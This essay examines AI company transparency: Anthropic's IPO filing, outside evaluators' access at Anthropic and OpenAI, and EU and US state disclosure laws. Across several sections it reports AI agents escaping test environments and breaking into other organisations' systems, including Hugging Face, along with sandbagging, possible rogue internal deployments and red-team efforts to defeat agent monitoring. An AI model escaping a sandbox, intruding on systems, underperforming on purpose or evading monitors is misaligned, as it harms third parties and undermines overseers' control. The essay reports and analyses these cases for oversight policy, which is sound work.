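| Whole year | About 4.6 | |

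Sales in the last quarter were already running at about $8.2 billion a year. They were still growing, so the pace in the final four weeks could easily have reached $9 billion a year. The run rate is based on December's sales, not the whole year's revenue.

A run rate is not a forecast, because customers can leave. The Indian Express (2026) reports that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back at any time. A run rate can also cover a different period from the accounts reported with it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a run rate for the end of October, while the accounts stop in September. Four times the third quarter's revenue is only $68 billion.

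Readers can compare Anthropic's run rate with its accounts, but OpenAI is still private. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Reuters in October that OpenAI had $50 billion in annualised revenue. OpenAI declined to comment, and nobody outside the company can check how it calculated the figure.

### Promises to buy computing

Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September and reported $518 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure. Newspapers gave different periods for the spending. Business Standard printed "in coming years", while Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) put the whole sum in the coming year. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on a later Reuters report, gives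 ten years. It adds that about 80% of the commitments either cannot be cancelled or require Anthropic to pay even if it does not use the capacity.

In its November amendment, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, of which only $69.8 billion was due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. A later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. The New York Times had counted up to $807 billion from the October filing, including deals that depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Some contracts are easier to leave than others. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from early 2027, but Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion through 2036 however much it uses.

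Anthropic could probably survive a delay of several months to a new model, even after paying staff and other costs. It held about $132 billion in September and raised roughly another $105 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares, which together come to more than three times the next year's commitments. The commitments up to 2030 are harder to meet without rapid growth, and the company acknowledges in the prospectus that it needs to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt it.

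On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors and the public can use the accounts to get some idea of how much money keeping this promise could cost, though not to tell whether he will keep it.

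### Who can influence the company

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell access to its Claude models through their cloud services, and compete with it. Microsoft does the same on a smaller scale. Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

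Anthropic does not name its largest customers. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. The top five customers' share of revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, so losing any one customer would now probably hurt less.

People who buy ordinary shares in Anthropic cannot outvote its founders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) notes that four of them are enough to decide an ordinary issue. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds another special share. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

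Amazon and Google hold shares without votes, so any influence they have comes mainly from their contracts. A supplier may have influence without a vote if it can favour its own models or charge higher fees. The trust's power also has limits. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support, and thinks the trustees look better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

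### Safety risks in a document for investors

The prospectus contains 88 risk factors over 93 pages. In the first, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so it has good reason to list nearly everything. That makes it hard for readers to tell likely dangers from remote ones. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions the risk to humanity's survival only briefly and makes the problem of controlling AI sound fairly ordinary.

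The specific facts are more useful than the general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission after a testing environment mistakenly gave them internet access. It also delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress.

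Anthropic estimates in its filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would cost it money. Outsiders could hardly have measured this conflict of interest without the filing.

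### Filings by other AI companies

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax published prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu reported revenue of about 191 million yuan and a net loss of about 2.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million and a net loss of $512 million for the first nine months of that year. Much of MiniMax's loss came from a rise in the value of investors' convertible shares, which also increased Anthropic's loss. Anthropic earned almost 50 times as much revenue as MiniMax in those nine months, so the Chinese filings show how differently companies with competing models can be financed.

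SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, went public in June 2026. It also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so readers can learn less about AI from its overall results than from those of a company that works almost entirely on AI. Google and Meta have published accounts for many years, but they too combine AI research with much larger businesses.

One company's filing can reveal another's business dealings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a competitor's prospectus that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic had published any accounts. The competitor was almost certainly SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic.

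### What accounts leave out

American accounting rules do not require companies to report safety spending separately. Companies could also easily inflate such a figure, because the same staff and computers often serve both safety and product research. Investors can see that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months, but that total covers both training models and running them for customers. Investors therefore cannot tell from it how much computing went into a particular model, which is one of the disclosures requested in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

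Accounts are also out of date by the time people read them. The SEC limits how old they can be, and National Law Review calculates that Anthropic's June figures would have become too old on 13 November to use for the listing. A laboratory can train and release a new model in that time.

### Reasons to keep accounts private

Dual-use arguments barely apply to financial records, since a revenue figure does not help anyone make a weapon. Some details, such as a datacentre's exact location or security arrangements, could help a hostile government, but a company can leave these out and still publish its totals. Evidence that AI is profitable might also draw more money and developers into the race. This resembles Bostrom's worry about revealing that something is possible, though Anthropic had already advertised its growth by publishing its run rate.

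The competitive objection is stronger. A customer who knows a laboratory's profit margin can bargain harder, and a rival can see which of the laboratory's prices it could afford to undercut. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and contract terms and might favour their own models. But those partners learned this by doing business with Anthropic, so keeping it from the public would not remove the risk. The SEC also lets companies black out some sensitive terms in the contracts they file.

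The disadvantage is greatest when only one competitor has to disclose. OpenAI can now study Anthropic's costs and margins without publishing its own. A rule that covered every large laboratory, listed or not, would remove much of this imbalance. British company law already does this to some extent. The rule would do less about foreign rivals, and private companies would lose one of the benefits of staying private.

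## Disclosure to outside evaluators and disclosure required by law

A laboratory's accounts contain a lot of information about its finances but very little about whether its models are safe. Judging safety requires access to test results, incident records and the behaviour of unreleased models. A laboratory that does not want to publish this material can show it to a few outsiders and let them report their conclusions. Governments can also require laboratories to publish some of it and send the rest to officials.

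The value of an outside evaluation is limited by its terms. The laboratory usually chooses the evaluator and decides what to show it. The laboratory may also remove passages from the report, and sometimes it can block the report altogether. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, its unedited chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before publication (METR 2026).

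METR saw more than evaluators often do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that its earlier test of OpenAI's o3 was not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell sandbagging from a lack of ability, but the model's written reasoning may show that the poor performance is deliberate.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

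METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside the companies that built them. It defined this as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could reveal. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it.

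METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Nobody could have reached this conclusion from released models alone, because it concerned unreleased models and the companies' own monitoring.

Ajeya Cotra based her criticism of METR's questionnaires on her experience running this project. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group within METR could see everything the companies had sent. Once the companies had finished their redactions, the group could talk to more of its peers, who raised many points it had not considered. So the confidentiality probably made METR's analysis worse, as well as keeping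 information from the public.

A company could also leave the study silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. A company with bad results could therefore keep them out of the study, and readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether a fifth company joined and left.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that the companies had removed nothing else important to those conclusions. This assurance is useful, but a reader who would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence might also consider different details important. METR admitted that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims.

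METR also depends on companies' goodwill. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. In the report, it concedes that it challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can allow for these compromises more easily because it disclosed them.

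### An investigation after an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited three researchers from AI safety nonprofits to investigate, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

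Three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would not have solved this without more people or more time.

OpenAI redacted confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that their drafting was also influenced by the fear that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. An evaluator can feel this pressure even if the company never asks for a change.

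### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that as recently as the 5th both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish.

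The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing a laboratory's confidential information without the laboratory's consent.

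Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

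Neither reply fully answers the concern. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted control over reports by new evaluators, who have the least bargaining power. OpenAI's assurance depends on what it counts as confidential, since a company that can define the word broadly can control a report without approving the whole text. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that, to judge a risk, an evaluator may need the information that a company considers most valuable.

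More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had by then signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluations. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Protection matters because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access, which Reuters described as follows.

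| Level | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge publicly |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | On terms similar to level 2 |

SecureBio started at level 1, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR was the only evaluator at level 3. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

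The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Customers have a strong claim to privacy, but their data could show how people misuse a model. Legal privilege protects confidential communication with lawyers, so it could cover part of what a company learns about an incident if its lawyers direct the investigation.

Anthropic has a good commercial reason to keep METR from seeing the architecture, but the ban makes it harder for METR to check an important safety claim. Whether a model reasons in neuralese, for example, depends on its design. METR can look for indirect signs in the model's behaviour and talk to staff, but it may have to take Anthropic's word for part of the answer.

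Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can then tell the public what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. This makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing, but the information stays unpublished, and readers who hear both sides cannot tell which is right.

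METR had used a more limited form of this check before. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* in Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw a version that included five passages Anthropic removed from the public one, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who has read the removed passages can at least say whether they contradict the published argument.

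Anthropic compared its new arrangement with outside evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. Anthropic did set some conditions for independence, such as that evaluators should not own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

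Evaluators may need privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluation fully if the company can observe the evaluators' work. A company that knows the tests in advance could prepare a model for them. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops, so they may struggle to keep their plans private.

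### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months, and two public reports |
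| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish what it learns |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can control information without editing a report. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also delays or blocks publication of the information that is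 hardest to get from documents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees the Apollo team may speak to freely. If any other employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to this restriction because staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

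This is less than employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also reported that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. All three thought the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide problems. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

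Evaluators can still find problems with narrow access. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR's list of publications includes a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. A short visit can be enough when evaluators have a specific system to attack, but it is less suited to finding other problems.

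### What European law requires

Companies can change or end all these arrangements, but the European Union's AI Act imposes duties that do not depend on their consent. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also adopt a copyright policy, give technical documentation to regulators who ask for it, and tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and cannot do.

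Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary. That summary contains much less than Ai2 releases with Olmo, and researchers could not use it to trace an unwanted behaviour to individual documents.

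The Commission also supports a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a detailed account of how it manages the most severe risks, and a report on each model. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where necessary, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials may therefore know far more than the public, and the Act requires them to protect trade secrets.

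The Code also expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify what this means, and warns that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. A company could therefore claim to follow the Code while offering much less access than Anthropic gives METR, and a regulator would have to decide whether that access was enough.

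### State laws in America

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most duties fall on those that earn over $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them.

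Developers also send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, although METR's report was about risks inside companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which gives officials a source of information the company does not control.

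New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents a warning shot.

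| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for those posing systemic risk | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| What the public gets | A summary of training content | Safety frameworks and model reports | Similar documents |
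| What officials get | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| What companies can withhold from the public | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar information |
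| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data. OpenAI published a single *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of both SB 53 and the European Code. People elsewhere can also use documents published to meet one jurisdiction's rules.

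When a company redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. METR can publicly criticise a redaction if it has seen the removed text, but it cannot reverse it. California's attorney general can sue a company, but may not have seen the removed text.

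The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Fines for separate violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. A European fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, which is more likely to affect a decision.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

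On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He accused it of creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about its safety testing. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

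California served OpenAI with a subpoena before suing it. The state's complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), says the company supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and has published a technical report and an independent one. It also told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. No court has tested the state's claims.

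If the state is right, even officials with legal powers can spend months trying to see what a company has redacted. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them. In September, OpenAI published new rules for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when it is unsure that an incident matters.

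### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not explain how to carry it out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties.

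The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors supported its commitments under the accord. But because the accord does not define independence or access, nobody can use it to show that OpenAI gave its assessors too little of either. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it requires a developer to describe the part that outside evaluators played but does not require it to give evaluators access.

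Some American legislators want to require independent checks on AI laboratories. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports one such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would create a market for outside evaluators. If there were more evaluators, a laboratory would find it harder to argue that nobody qualified was available, but if allowed to choose, it might replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself.

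### How far evaluators can stand in for the public

A few trusted people can substitute for public scrutiny fairly well when the question is specific. If a company claims that it monitors all its agents, an evaluator with access to the records can check whether it does. Publishing every weakness in the monitoring system would help attackers, and perhaps the agents themselves, evade it. The public mainly needs to know how serious the weaknesses were and whether the company fixed them.

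Outside evaluators are a poorer substitute for openness when nobody knows what to look for. The researchers who traced Olmo's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples did not need Ai2 to select them, approve their question or clear their report. An embedded team of six has to choose a few questions, and if it overlooks something, nobody else outside the laboratory can look through the same material. Employee-like access helps because the team can follow an unexpected lead, which METR could not do with a questionnaire.

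Decisions about disclosure are hardest when a secret is both valuable and essential for judging a risk, as a model's architecture may be. The company should not decide such cases alone, because it profits from the secret. An evaluator who wants to publish everything relevant to safety may give too little weight to how much this would help competitors. A regulator or court could read the disputed passage privately and decide whether the company must disclose it, or require the company to publish a description that conveys the risk but not the method. This would be slower than letting the company decide, so reviews of urgent warnings would need a short deadline.

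Each additional evaluator also gives attackers another place from which they could steal secrets. METR lets its researchers see records only of models they have permission to study (METR, 2026). But it reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A laboratory can reasonably require strong security before it gives evaluators access, but that doesn't justify controlling their conclusions.
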